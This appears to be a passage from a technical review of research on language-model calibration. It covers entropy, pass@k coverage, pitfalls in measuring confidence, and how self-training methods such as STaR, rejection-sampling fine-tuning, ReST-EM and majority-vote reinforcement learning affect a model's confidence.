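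Larger models had almost the same problem on articles and stories. The fitted trend implies that cutting the error tenfold could take about ten billion times as much data. On code, the error shrank moderately as models got larger.

A base model that writes long texts can therefore have too much entropy, and reducing it can be a correction. But the usual ways of reducing it also make the model worse at predicting human text. Lowering the sampling temperature reduced entropy but raised log loss on human text, so the model gave less probability to what people actually write. Instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow requests, had the same two effects. In the Qwen2.5 family, both effects were greater in larger models, and the largest models ended up with entropy below their log loss. This pattern did not hold in every family, and size may not be the cause, since developers may tune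 small and large models differently.

Cao and colleagues prove that a model could correct its entropy without raising log loss if it adjusted each token's probability according to how uncertain the rest of the text would be after that token. The procedure in the proof is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position in the text and every token in the vocabulary.

### Calibration over meanings

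Agreement among samples ignores wording if researchers group the samples by meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues do. Formally, if $B(y)$ is the answer that a text $y$ expresses, the probability of answer $k$ to question $x$ is

$$\pi(k \mid x) = \sum_{y\,:\,B(y)=k} p(y \mid x)$$

The model's confidence is the largest of these probabilities. By this measure, the model in the third row of the table has 70% confidence both before and after training.

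Base models' calibration in this sense is a little surprising, because nothing in their training refers to meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it as a by-product of minimising log loss. A model that is 70% confident on some set of questions but right only 60% of the time could lower its loss by moving some probability away from every text that expresses its top answer. If that change is easy to learn, the model should already have learned it during pretraining.

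The change is easy only if the model can estimate, before writing its first token, how likely it is to reach each answer. This is plausible for a question about the capital of France but not for a problem that takes a page of working. The theory therefore predicts good calibration when base models answer directly and allows poor calibration when they reason first, and the researchers found both.

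They also tested the explanation more directly by training a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 models. The add-on had to predict the distribution of the model's answers to school mathematics problems, without writing out the working. Calibration was better where the add-on could learn this distribution more easily. The test covers one dataset and one model family, but it's good evidence because training the add-on doesn't require the correct answers.

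Size made little difference to the calibration of base models that answered directly, and even those with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, didn't shift the confidence of models tuned as assistants in a consistent direction. They were underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on harder, mostly competition-level problems. Reinforcement learning and preference training maximise a reward instead of minimising log loss, so the theory gives no reason to expect models to be calibrated afterwards, though it doesn't rule it out.

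Self-training on selected samples still minimises log loss, but on the filtered answers. The model will therefore probably be calibrated to those answers rather than to the truth, like the students in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that learned only their teacher's top answer. That prediction is an extrapolation from the theory.

The length of training probably matters too. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that base language models are better calibrated than many image classifiers because developers stop pretraining before log loss on new text starts to rise. Developers of image classifiers often keep training for as long as the error rate falls. Fine-tuning a language model for many passes over a small dataset can continue past the point where log loss on new text starts to rise, which probably makes calibration worse.

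### When one attempt improves and many attempts get worse

Many papers judge whether training has narrowed a model by its *coverage*, the share of problems it can solve within a given number of attempts. The standard measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts is right, averaged over problems. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, this probability is again $1-(1-p)^k$ for that problem. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 12,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 500 others. The model had to answer without any working.

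| Passes over the training data | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

The model got better at solving problems in one attempt but much worse at solving them in thousands of attempts. This can't happen on a single problem, because raising $p$, the chance that one attempt succeeds, also raises pass@k. Training must therefore have raised $p$ on some problems and lowered it on others.

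Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two problems. One model always solves the first and never solves the second, so it scores 50% however many attempts it gets. Another solves each problem 10% of the time, so it scores 10% with one attempt, but it overtakes the first model at seven attempts and approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows.

Here, the loss of coverage came with overconfidence. The probability that the model gave its greedy answer rose with each pass over the data, and by the end only a small portion of its highly confident answers were right. However, the training answers came from the dataset rather than the model, so this is evidence about repeated training on hard targets in general. The effect was much milder when the model learned from full worked solutions. Between the first and fifth passes, pass@1 rose from 4.3% to 9.9% and pass@64 from 51.2% to 60.9%, slightly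 below its peak of 61.7%.

Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, trace the loss of coverage to points where a solution could continue in several ways and the text so far doesn't show which is right. They trained two small models to find a path through a graph that branches at the first step. As training went on, pass@1 improved, while pass@k for larger $k$ rose and then fell. The models came to assign very high probability to their first step, whether it was right or wrong. When the researchers wrote the same paths backwards, from the target to the start, the models had no choice to make and coverage stayed almost perfect.

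They then tested school mathematics, using a training set with half of the solutions in ordinary language and half in code. When each problem appeared with only one kind of solution, the model learned to commit to one kind for each problem, and coverage eventually fell sharply. Coverage fell only a little when each problem appeared with both kinds. This fits the earlier point about memorisation, because one target per prompt lets a model become certain of choices that the prompt doesn't justify.

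The evidence on reinforcement learning is more mixed. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that the solution paths of trained models were already present in their base models, and that on some problems the base model could find a correct path while the trained model could not. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found no consistent loss of this kind, as gains in pass@1 generally came with gains in pass@5 and pass@10. Both findings can hold if the loss appears only after many more attempts. Ten attempts would probably also have revealed much less of the loss in Chen and colleagues' experiment than a few hundred did.

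### What pass@k reveals about confidence

Even where coverage clearly falls, pass@k can't show whether a model is calibrated, because it doesn't depend on how the model spreads its probability over wrong answers. Suppose two models each give the right answer to a question 30% of the time, so their pass@k is identical for every $k$. The first model gives the same wrong answer the remaining 70% of the time, so its top answer is wrong, with 70% confidence. The second spreads the remaining 70% evenly over seventy wrong answers, so its top answer is right, with 30% confidence.

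Maximising pass@k doesn't require calibration either. In the earlier example of ten prompts that a model can't tell apart, A is right 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. The calibrated probability of A is therefore 50%, but the probability that maximises pass@k is 100% for one attempt, 61% for two, 48% for three and 44% for four. A developer who trained this model for two attempts would make it overconfident, and one who trained it for four would make it slightly underconfident.

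Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school mathematics in two ways. They used rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the shortest correct solution among eight samples, and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores each sample against the others for the same prompt. The changes below are averages over three runs.

| | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | GRPO |
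|---|---|---|
| Change in token entropy | +0.028 | −0.055 |
| Change in entropy of final answers | +0.091 | −0.164 |
| pass@1 after training | 57.1% | 63.4% |
| pass@8 after training | 91.0% | 91.4% |
| pass@32 after training | 97.2% | 96.9% |

The two methods moved entropy in opposite directions, but their pass@8 and pass@32 scores did not reliably differ. Part of the difference in answer entropy comes from accuracy, since a model that is right less often can give more different wrong answers. However, GRPO's correct solutions were also about 15% less varied in their wording, even after the researchers adjusted for length.

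Rejection-sampling fine-tuning raised entropy here. Keeping one solution per problem should cause little sharpening, as the ten-prompt example showed, and the model became slightly less accurate than before training. So the higher entropy was hardly a sign of better training. Rath and colleagues did not measure calibration. They note that other studies, with larger models and harder problems, have found conflicting effects of GRPO on entropy.

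Sampling more freely doesn't easily restore lost variety. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 14 language models put too much probability on a few valid continuations, while their less likely tokens were a mixture of valid and invalid ones. Sampling more of those less likely tokens therefore adds mistakes as well as variety. The researchers call this miscalibration, but they are referring to the probabilities of valid and invalid tokens, not a mismatch between confidence and accuracy.

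### Measurement traps

Measuring confidence directly has its own problems. One is that **raw ECE improves with any drop in confidence** when a model starts out very overconfident. In one version of the Qwen experiment, Sumit and colleagues replaced half of the model's own answers with reference answers from the dataset. Raw ECE fell (improved) by 0.072 over five rounds, but when measured from a calibrated start, the model's confidence had dropped to 19 points below its accuracy.

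Both numbers are correct. Someone using the raw probabilities would have been better off, because the original model was so overconfident that even a large drop in confidence left it overconfident, but anyone who kept using a temperature fitted to the original model would have been much worse off.

Saturated probabilities cause a different problem for AUROC. The original Qwen model gave its top option a probability of at least 0.999999 on 283 of the 600 questions. If a program stores these probabilities with limited precision, many become equal, and AUROC counts a tie between a right and a wrong answer as half a success.

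For example, suppose a right answer has log-odds of 20 and a wrong one has log-odds of 16. Both probabilities round to 1.000000, so they tie. If training divides the log-odds by ten, the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.83, and the right answer ranks first. AUROC rises even though the order of the two answers by log-odds hasn't changed. Sumit and colleagues avoided ties by ranking exact log-probabilities.

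A third trap is that a model's confidence can depend on who appears to have given the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* measured this effect in six open chat models by asking for their confidence in each of the four options on multiple-choice exam questions. When an option appeared as the model's own reply rather than the user's, average confidence was 16 points higher for P(True), 18 points higher for stated percentages and 27 points higher for ratings in words, such as "very high". GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points.

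The study recommends presenting a model's answer as the user's, which lowered ECE by 10 to 26 points on average, depending on the method. This is easy to do, but the drop in raw ECE overstates the benefit. Only one option in four is right, so a calibrated model's confidences in the four should add up to 100%. They added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers were presented as the model's own, and to between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's. Confidence was so inflated that almost anything that lowered it would have reduced ECE, even if the model had become no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

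The bias can also distort comparisons of a model before and after self-training. If researchers asked the original model about answers in the user's message and the retrained model about answers in its own replies, they could find 16 to 27 points of extra confidence even if the training had changed nothing.

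## What does fine-tuning on a model's own correct reasoning do to its calibration?

When a model writes out its working, a developer can check the final answer and, if it is right, keep the whole solution as training data. Three papers from 2022 and 2023 helped make this a common way to train language models on mathematics and code. They report accuracy rather than calibration, and few later studies have measured the effect on calibration directly. But the methods keep different numbers of solutions per problem, and the ten-prompt example suggests that this number strongly affects confidence.

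### STaR, rejection-sampling fine-tuning and ReST-EM

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, introduced the Self-Taught Reasoner. It needs a pretrained model, problems with known answers and about ten worked examples. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes one solution to each problem, using greedy decoding.
2. For each problem it gets wrong, the developer adds the right answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model writes a new solution. The researchers call this *rationalization*.
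3. The developer keeps every solution that ends in the right answer, and deletes the hints.
4. The developer fine-tunes the original pretrained model on these solutions. The resulting model writes the solutions for the next round.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, this brought the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J to 72.5% accuracy. Without rationalization it reached 68.8%, and a version trained to answer without reasoning reached 60.0%.

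The name *rejection-sampling fine-tuning* comes from Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They used Llama models and GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, and ran a single round:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on human-written solutions.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem at a temperature of 0.7.
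3. Discard solutions with a wrong answer or faulty arithmetic.
4. Where several solutions use the same list of equations, keep one of them.
5. Add these to the human-written solutions and fine-tune the pretrained model on the combined set.

Accuracy on test problems rose from 35.9% to 41.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model, but didn't improve for one with 33 billion.

ReST-EM, from Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, went back to several rounds, this time with Google's much larger PaLM 2 models:

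1. Sample 32 solutions to each mathematics problem, or 64 to each programming problem, at a temperature of 0.7.
2. Keep the correct ones, up to ten per problem.
3. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on them.
4. Repeat, using the new model to write the solutions.

The "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between estimating hidden quantities (here, the solutions) and refitting a model to them. In the derivation, the ideal training distribution for a prompt $x$ is

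$$q(y \mid x) \;\propto\; r(x,y)\,p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $r$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. Since $q$ adds up to one for each prompt, every solvable prompt has equal weight. The training objective that the researchers actually use drops this normalisation, which brings back the double counting that made the ten-prompt model overconfident. The cap of ten solutions, which Singh and colleagues added so that easy problems wouldn't dominate the data, removes part of it.

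Developers now often use such solutions as one stage in a longer process. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) write in *Thinking Out Loud* that reasoning models are typically trained first by fine-tuning on written-out reasoning and then by reinforcement learning. The solutions often come from a stronger model, and the procedure is then no longer self-training. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes this form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which a teacher such as GPT-4 writes the solutions.

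### Which correct solutions reach the training set

The table shows each method applied to the ten prompts that a model can't tell apart, where A is right half the time. The last column is the share of training data that ends in A, which is also the confidence in A a model would learn from one round.

| Method | Solutions kept per problem | Each round trains | Confidence in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR without rationalization | at most one, from greedy decoding | the pretrained model | 100% |
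| STaR, if every hint works | one | the pretrained model | 50% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | one per distinct list of equations | the pretrained model (one round) | about 50% |
| ReST-EM with 32 samples | up to ten | the pretrained model | 59% |

(For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the calculation assumes five equally likely lists of equations for each answer.)

In an example with ten prompts, STaR without rationalization ends up as badly calibrated as majority voting, even though every training answer is correct. Greedy decoding answers A to all ten prompts, and the filter keeps the five solutions where A is correct. A model that generalises from these becomes certain of A but is still right only half the time. Another round changes nothing, because greedy decoding never produces the other answers, B and C.

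Rationalization puts the problems the model failed back into the training set. If the model writes an acceptable solution each time it gets a hint, the set contains five As, three Bs and two Cs, the same as with true labels. Hinted solutions also affect the weights more. Zelikman and colleagues note that the model was already most confident in its unaided solutions, so those provide a weaker gradient.

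In practice, many hints fail. In the final CommonsenseQA run, the training set covered 78.2% of the problems without hints, and hints added another 8.5%, or about 39% of the problems that were left. At that rate, the ten-prompt model would have 72% confidence in A. On GSM8K, hints added only 0.5% of the problems, and more than 70% stayed out of the training set, so rationalization could have done very little for calibration there.

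**Removing duplicates** makes a problem's weight depend on how many different routes lead to the answer, rather than on how often the model solves it. This can also distort confidence. If the A-prompts had ten routes each and the others had two, A would make up 83% of the data. Yuan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 53.3 correct solutions per problem, but only 5.25 with distinct equations. Their 33-billion-parameter model wrote 88.7 correct solutions per problem, but only 2.78 distinct ones.

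A developer who looks only at accuracy has little reason to notice any of this. Yuan and colleagues got similar accuracy with and without duplicates, though removing them helped slightly in three of four models and saved a lot of training time.

The cap in ReST-EM lowers the ten-prompt model's confidence in A from 72% to 59%. Some overconfidence remains because the model solves C-prompts too rarely to reach ten solutions and sampling at a temperature of 0.7 favours A from the start. Problems that the model never solves are missing from the fine-tuning data. On MATH, a set of competition problems, PaLM 2-L generated at least one correct solution for about 5,000 of the 7,500 training problems.

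All three methods restart from the original pretrained model each round, which limits how often the same weights are trained on the same problems. Singh and colleagues compared this with continuing from the previous round's model. Both approaches had similar accuracy on the programming problems used for training, but restarting did much better on a different programming test. Restarting only partly prevents confidence from rising, because the sharper model still generates the next round's data. If a developer keeps every correct sample drawn at a temperature of 1, two rounds raise the ten-prompt model's confidence in A to 78%, whether or not training restarts.

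Real models also learn things that the ten-prompt model can't. After ReST-EM, PaLM 2-L had a higher pass@k at every $k$ tested, and the accuracy of its majority answer over 64 samples on MATH rose from 44.0% to 48.8%. Majority-vote accuracy would not have risen if training had only moved probability towards the answers the model already gave most often, so at least some of any added confidence was probably justified.

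### Reasoning written with the answer in view

Rationalization can correct how often a model gives each answer but still leave it overconfident after it has written out its reasoning. Suppose the ten-prompt model now gives A, B and C in the right proportions, but each solution presents its own answer as certain. Agreement among samples gives A a calibrated confidence of 50%. But the probability the model assigns to its final answer after the reasoning is close to 1 every time, although a random sample is right only 38% of the time. Whether the model is calibrated therefore depends on which measure of confidence a researcher uses.

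Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how much less doubt a model expresses when it can see a solution. They chose 100 mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between an eighth and half of the time, and counted how often it used ten words such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps". The model used these words 182.5 times per response without help, and 8.8 times with a complete solution in the prompt. Much of the drop came from shorter responses, but the rate per thousand tokens also fell, from 14.0 to 4.7.

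They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses of each kind. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, accuracy fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the unaided responses and to 20.2% after training on the guided ones. The model trained on guided responses had learned to write as if it had a solution to follow, which it did not have at test time.

A hint in STaR is much weaker than this because it contains only the answer. When Kim and colleagues gave the model a short solution without the long reasoning behind it, the count fell only to 159.8. A bare answer would probably remove even less doubt. Suppressing doubt can also hurt reasoning when there is no hint. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) fine-tuned models on 800 of their own correct solutions, written under an instruction not to express uncertainty,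 and their reasoning got worse. Both experiments measured accuracy and expressions of doubt, so the effect on calibration is an inference.

Hints also let bad reasoning through the filter. One failure came from a version of STaR that included some hints in the training prompts. The question was where Billy had been waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The model's reasoning was that people wait for flights at an airport, but its final answer was "train station", which was the hint. Singh and colleagues found in early tests that rationalization substantially increased the number of solutions with a right answer and wrong reasoning, and they left it out of ReST-EM.

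A model that remembers a problem can know the answer without a hint. Yuan and colleagues sampled solutions to the same problems they had just used for fine-tuning. Their 33-billion-parameter model got 89% of these samples right, but only 55% of new problems. Solutions it partly remembered may well sound more certain than solutions it had to work out, although the researchers didn't test this.

### Doubt without failures

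Keeping only correct solutions also removes the evidence that hesitant solutions are more likely to be wrong. Suppose half of a model's solutions are hesitant and half are assured. The hesitant ones are right 40% of the time and the assured ones 90%, so overall accuracy is 65%. Filtering reduces the hesitant share from 50% to 31%, and leaves no examples of a hesitant solution that fails for the model to train on.

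If each solution also ends with a calibrated confidence number, either 40% or 90%, keeping only the correct solutions raises the average number in the training data from 65% to 75%. A model that can't tell in advance which problems will be hard would learn to state these higher numbers, even if it became no more accurate. A model would be less affected if it could tell, because the hard problems left in the data would still come with solutions that express low confidence.

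*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests this directly on a model trained to state its confidence. Training the reasoning and answers on only the correct responses slightly raised accuracy. But when the confidence numbers were also trained on only those responses, calibration was worse than when they were trained on all responses. The incorrect responses therefore helped the model learn confidence, even though they were bad examples of reasoning.

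When the model doesn't state its confidence, the evidence is less direct and mostly concerns entropy. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared GRPO, which also trains on wrong samples, with a method that repeatedly samples from the current model and trains only on correct solutions. Entropy fell much faster with the second method. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy collapsed most severely when training used only tokens from samples that scored at least as well as the average for their prompt. Training only on tokens from below-average samples kept entropy high.

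Training against a wrong answer lowers its probability and raises the probability of alternatives, which can keep a model from settling on an answer too early. But lower entropy doesn't necessarily mean overconfidence, and in an experiment by Rath and colleagues, training on only correct solutions slightly raised entropy.

### A large improvement on Qwen3-4B

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) report the most favourable result for fine-tuning on self-generated solutions. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on seven tasks, with ordinary supervised fine-tuning in one run and GRPO in another. For the four tasks with fixed options, they measured the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For mathematics and two versions of a trivia test, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and measured the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

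| Average over seven tasks | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.2% | 82.0% | 80.6% |
| ECE | 0.163 | 0.034 | 0.135 |
| AUROC | 0.806 | 0.879 | 0.809 |

Their explanation resembles the one Nakkiran and colleagues gave for base models. Supervised fine-tuning is maximum-likelihood estimation, which fits the model's probabilities to the frequencies in the training data, while GRPO maximises a reward.

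The argument is sound if the training data represent the task, as Xie and colleagues say. But a correctness filter can make the data unrepresentative. STaR without rationalization also maximises likelihood, yet it makes the ten-prompt model certain of A.

The training data explain why this didn't happen in the Qwen experiment. For the four tasks with fixed options, the researchers used the datasets' original labels, so this part wasn't self-training. For mathematics and trivia, they trained on the model's own correct answers, sampling until one was right and keeping only that one, which is close to using true labels. But they also added self-evaluation examples, a mixture of right and wrong answers that taught the model when to say "Yes" and when to say "No".

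In all seven tasks, supervised fine-tuning directly trained the probability that the researchers later used as confidence. The average ECE fell from 0.165 to 0.022 on the four tasks with dataset labels, and from 0.161 to 0.049 on the three tasks with self-evaluation. The comparison doesn't include a model trained only on the filtered solutions, so it can't isolate their effect. Because confidence was trained directly, the solutions may have contributed very little to the gain in calibration.

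Fine-tuning on the model's own solutions raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 92.5% to 94.6%, while fine-tuning on the human-written GSM8K solutions lowered it to 83.1%.

On the trivia test without supporting documents, accuracy barely changed, so the effect on confidence is easier to see. The original model had an average confidence of 72% but was right 54% of the time. When its answers were divided into tenths by confidence, six of the groups had confidence that rounded to 100.0%, although their accuracy ranged from 45% to 94%. After supervised fine-tuning, average confidence was 54% and accuracy was 53%, with confidence ranging from about 12% in the lowest tenth to 94% in the highest. This improvement supports training confidence on examples of both success and failure.

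According to the abstract, GRPO degraded confidence reliability, but ECE was slightly lower than in the starting model and AUROC was practically unchanged. The starting model had already been through GRPO, so this comparison doesn't show the effect of a first round of reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, and *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) also warns that ECE can fall during reinforcement learning simply because accuracy rises. This explanation fits most of the seven tasks.

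It doesn't fit the trivia test, where GRPO raised accuracy by only 0.2 points but lowered ECE from 0.255 to 0.191. Average confidence fell from 72% to 50%, near the accuracy of 54%, but nearly every individual confidence was still close to 0 or 1. The reward for self-evaluation explains this well. It was 1 for a correct "Yes" or "No" and 0 otherwise, so the best policy is always to give the likelier answer, even if it is only 60% likely to be correct. The model learned to say "Yes" about as often as it should, but it didn't learn to express intermediate confidence.

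### Reasoning copied from stronger models

Zeng and colleagues found a less favourable pattern in models of 14 and 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on about 800,000 outputs from a much larger reasoning model. They compared the confidence percentages these models stated with those stated by ordinary assistants built from the same base models.

| Model | AIME accuracy | AIME ECE | SimpleQA ECE | FreshQA ECE |
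|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B assistant | 11.3% | 0.760 | 0.625 | 0.436 |
| 14B, trained on reasoning | 46.7% | 0.342 | 0.719 | 0.523 |
| 32B assistant | 9.7% | 0.752 | 0.623 | 0.438 |
| 32B, trained on reasoning | 65.7% | 0.240 | 0.702 | 0.483 |

With the reasoning training, expected calibration error was much lower on competition mathematics but higher on the factual question sets SimpleQA and FreshQA. Most of the gain on mathematics came from higher accuracy. Assuming all of the calibration error is overconfidence, the 32-billion-parameter models' average stated confidence was about 85% without the training and 90% with it, while accuracy rose from 10% to 66%. Confidence on mathematics also became better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with AUROC rising from 0.695 to 0.813.

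On factual questions, long reasoning adds little if the model doesn't have the fact. The models trained on reasoning were about as accurate as the assistants but declined to answer far less often. On the two factual tests together, the 14-billion-parameter assistant left 1,136 questions unanswered, against 102 for the reasoning model of the same size. At 32 billion parameters, the numbers were 2,492 and 76. The reasoning models correctly answered only 2.4% and 3.7% of the extra questions they attempted, and their ECE on those questions was about 0.72.

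You would expect this from training data without failures, because a filter that accepts only correct answers rejects every "I don't know", even when that is the best available response. But the comparison can't isolate the filter's effect, because the assistants had extra training that probably taught them to decline, and most of the reasoning models started from base models without it. Zeng and colleagues checked two other reasoning models that did start from assistants, and these also left very few questions unanswered (43 and 78).

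The harm wasn't universal. Reinforcement learning after the reasoning training lowered ECE on SimpleQA from 0.702 to 0.624 at 32 billion parameters, roughly the level of the assistant. The full-size DeepSeek-R1 was better calibrated on both factual tests than DeepSeek-V3, the assistant used for comparison. The smaller models may also have copied confidence that only their stronger teacher's knowledge justified, like the small image classifiers that learned from more accurate teachers. This is less of a problem for a model trained on its own solutions.

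### How little has been measured directly

Few studies have directly measured calibration before and after training a model only on its own filtered reasoning. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) mainly found that overconfidence grows as a model revises its own answers, but they tested this through prompting, without changing the model's weights. They also fine-tuned two models on another group's self-correction data, which improved calibration in an older Llama assistant and worsened it in a reasoning model. Neither model was trained on its own filtered solutions. Sumit and colleagues trained an initially calibrated model on its own answers, but did not filter them for correctness.

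One such measurement wouldn't settle much either, because the result can depend on the confidence score used and the length of training. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 12 scores on six models and three datasets before and after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and found substantial differences between the scores. It also tracked the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 0 if confidence is no better than chance at picking out wrong answers and 1 if it is perfect. This ratio fell by as much as 0.29 from one pass over the training data to the next.

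## What happens when a model's own vote or likelihood selects the training data?

Majority-vote self-training doesn't need known correct answers, and it often raises accuracy, sometimes by a lot. But it also trains the model to give the same answer across samples, which can make agreement among samples useless as a measure of confidence. If training goes on long enough, agreement can approach 100% on every question, including the ones the model gets wrong.

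### From voting to training on the vote

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced a voting method that samples several worked solutions from a model and selects the most common final answer. This raised accuracy on arithmetic and commonsense questions without changing the model's weights, and the share of solutions that agreed on the answer gave a useful estimate of uncertainty.

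Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, then trained on the winners. They used a version of Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters:

1. Sample 32 solutions to each question at a temperature of 0.7.
2. Find the most common final answer.
3. Keep every solution that reaches it and discard the rest.
4. Fine-tune the model on the kept solutions.

On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the accuracy of the model's vote rose from 74.4% to 82.1% after training. Single solutions from the trained model were about as accurate as the original model's votes.

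The researchers argue that wrong majorities did limited harm because the original model's agreement was well calibrated on the training questions. A wrong majority answer usually had fewer solutions supporting it than a correct one, so it added fewer solutions to the training set. The researchers also raised the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.2 after training, which would make sense if the model's solutions had become less varied.

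Test-time reinforcement learning (*TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on the test questions themselves, without their answers. The model writes 64 solutions to each question, and the most common answer is treated as correct. Training then uses a random 32 of those solutions, with a reward of 1 for matching that answer and 0 otherwise. After each update, the new model votes again. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Its average over four tests rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although it lost 1.4 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many variants have followed, and *MS-TTRL* (2026) notes that most of them still rely on how often the model gives each answer.

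### Why both methods favour the same answer

Fine-tuning on the winners and rewarding agreement look different, but they push the model in the same direction. Take the earlier model that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so that A wins the vote. Fine-tuning on a winning sample raises the log-probability of A, which changes the three logits in proportion to +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. Rewarding agreement raises the probability of A itself, and

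$$\nabla p_A = p_A\,\nabla \log p_A$$

so the average changes are half as large: +0.25, −0.15 and −0.10. As with hard pseudo-labels in classifiers, both pushes continue until A has a probability of 1, whether or not A is right.

GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that TTRL normally uses, rescales the rewards within each group of samples. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) show in *What If Consensus Lies?* that if a fraction $f$ of the samples gave the winning answer, each of those samples gets a weight of $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$. This weight is 0.33 when 90% of the samples agree and 3 when only 10% do. Each sample with the winning answer therefore has the most influence when the fewest samples agree, which is also when that answer is most likely to be wrong.

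How often the model votes matters in practice. Huang, Gu and colleagues trained on the original model's votes, whereas TTRL takes a new vote at every update, so the label for a question can change. Updating the labels can help. In one of Zuo and colleagues' runs, the majority answer became more accurate throughout training, and their trained models could be more accurate than the original model's majority vote. This was impossible in the ten-prompt model, but real models can presumably do it because training on one problem improves their answers to others.

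### Convergence to the first majority

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compare majority voting with other *intrinsic* rewards, which are computed from the model alone. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Some of these rewards measure agreement among samples, while others measure the certainty of a single output, for example by its likelihood or the average entropy of its tokens. The researchers show that all of these rewards can be written in terms of a cross-entropy between two distributions, and that they all sharpen the model's initial distribution.

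They work out the case of majority voting in detail. If $p$ is the total probability of all texts that end in the majority answer, and $\beta$ is the weight of the usual penalty for moving away from the current model, the best response to the reward is a new probability $p'$ with

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor. With $\beta = 1$, the answer's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.73, then 0.88, then 0.95.

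They prove that $p$ converges to 1 geometrically, assuming that the majority answer never changes and that every update raises its probability. In the limit, the model gives only its initial majority answer. The solutions that lead to this answer keep their relative probabilities, so their wording can still vary.

The theorem's result depends heavily on its assumptions. The first assumption fails for models whose majority answers improve during training, like those of Zuo et al. The geometric rate also assumes that each update reaches the optimum, while real training takes small steps. Still, the theorem describes training on a single problem well. He et al. trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with an entropy-based reward. In 22 cases, the model only became more certain of the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right,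 and one from right to wrong.

### Early gains and later collapse

On large sets of problems, accuracy rises at first and then falls. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, rewarding agreement with the model's majority vote in one run and with the true answers in another. Early on, the majority-vote run matched or beat the true-answer run on three competition tests. After that, the model's answers continued to agree more with each other while accuracy declined. The researchers varied four settings across five intrinsic rewards, and nearly every run eventually got worse. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes over the data.

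The five rewards failed in different ways. Majority voting and a reward for distributions far from uniform both degraded slowly. Rewarding the probability of the whole text led to very short answers, since every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. The likelihoods here come from the model in training, which can raise its own reward just by writing more predictable text. In the sharpening experiments of Huang, Block and colleagues, they came from a fixed starting model.

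The time to collapse also depends on the model. He and colleagues counted the updates until the reward matched the truth for fewer than 1% of samples. Giving 0 to a wrong answer also counts as a match, so a match rate this low means in practice that nearly every sample gives the majority answer and that answer is wrong. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models took 14 to 195 updates to reach this threshold. Models that took longer to collapse also tended to gain more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers.

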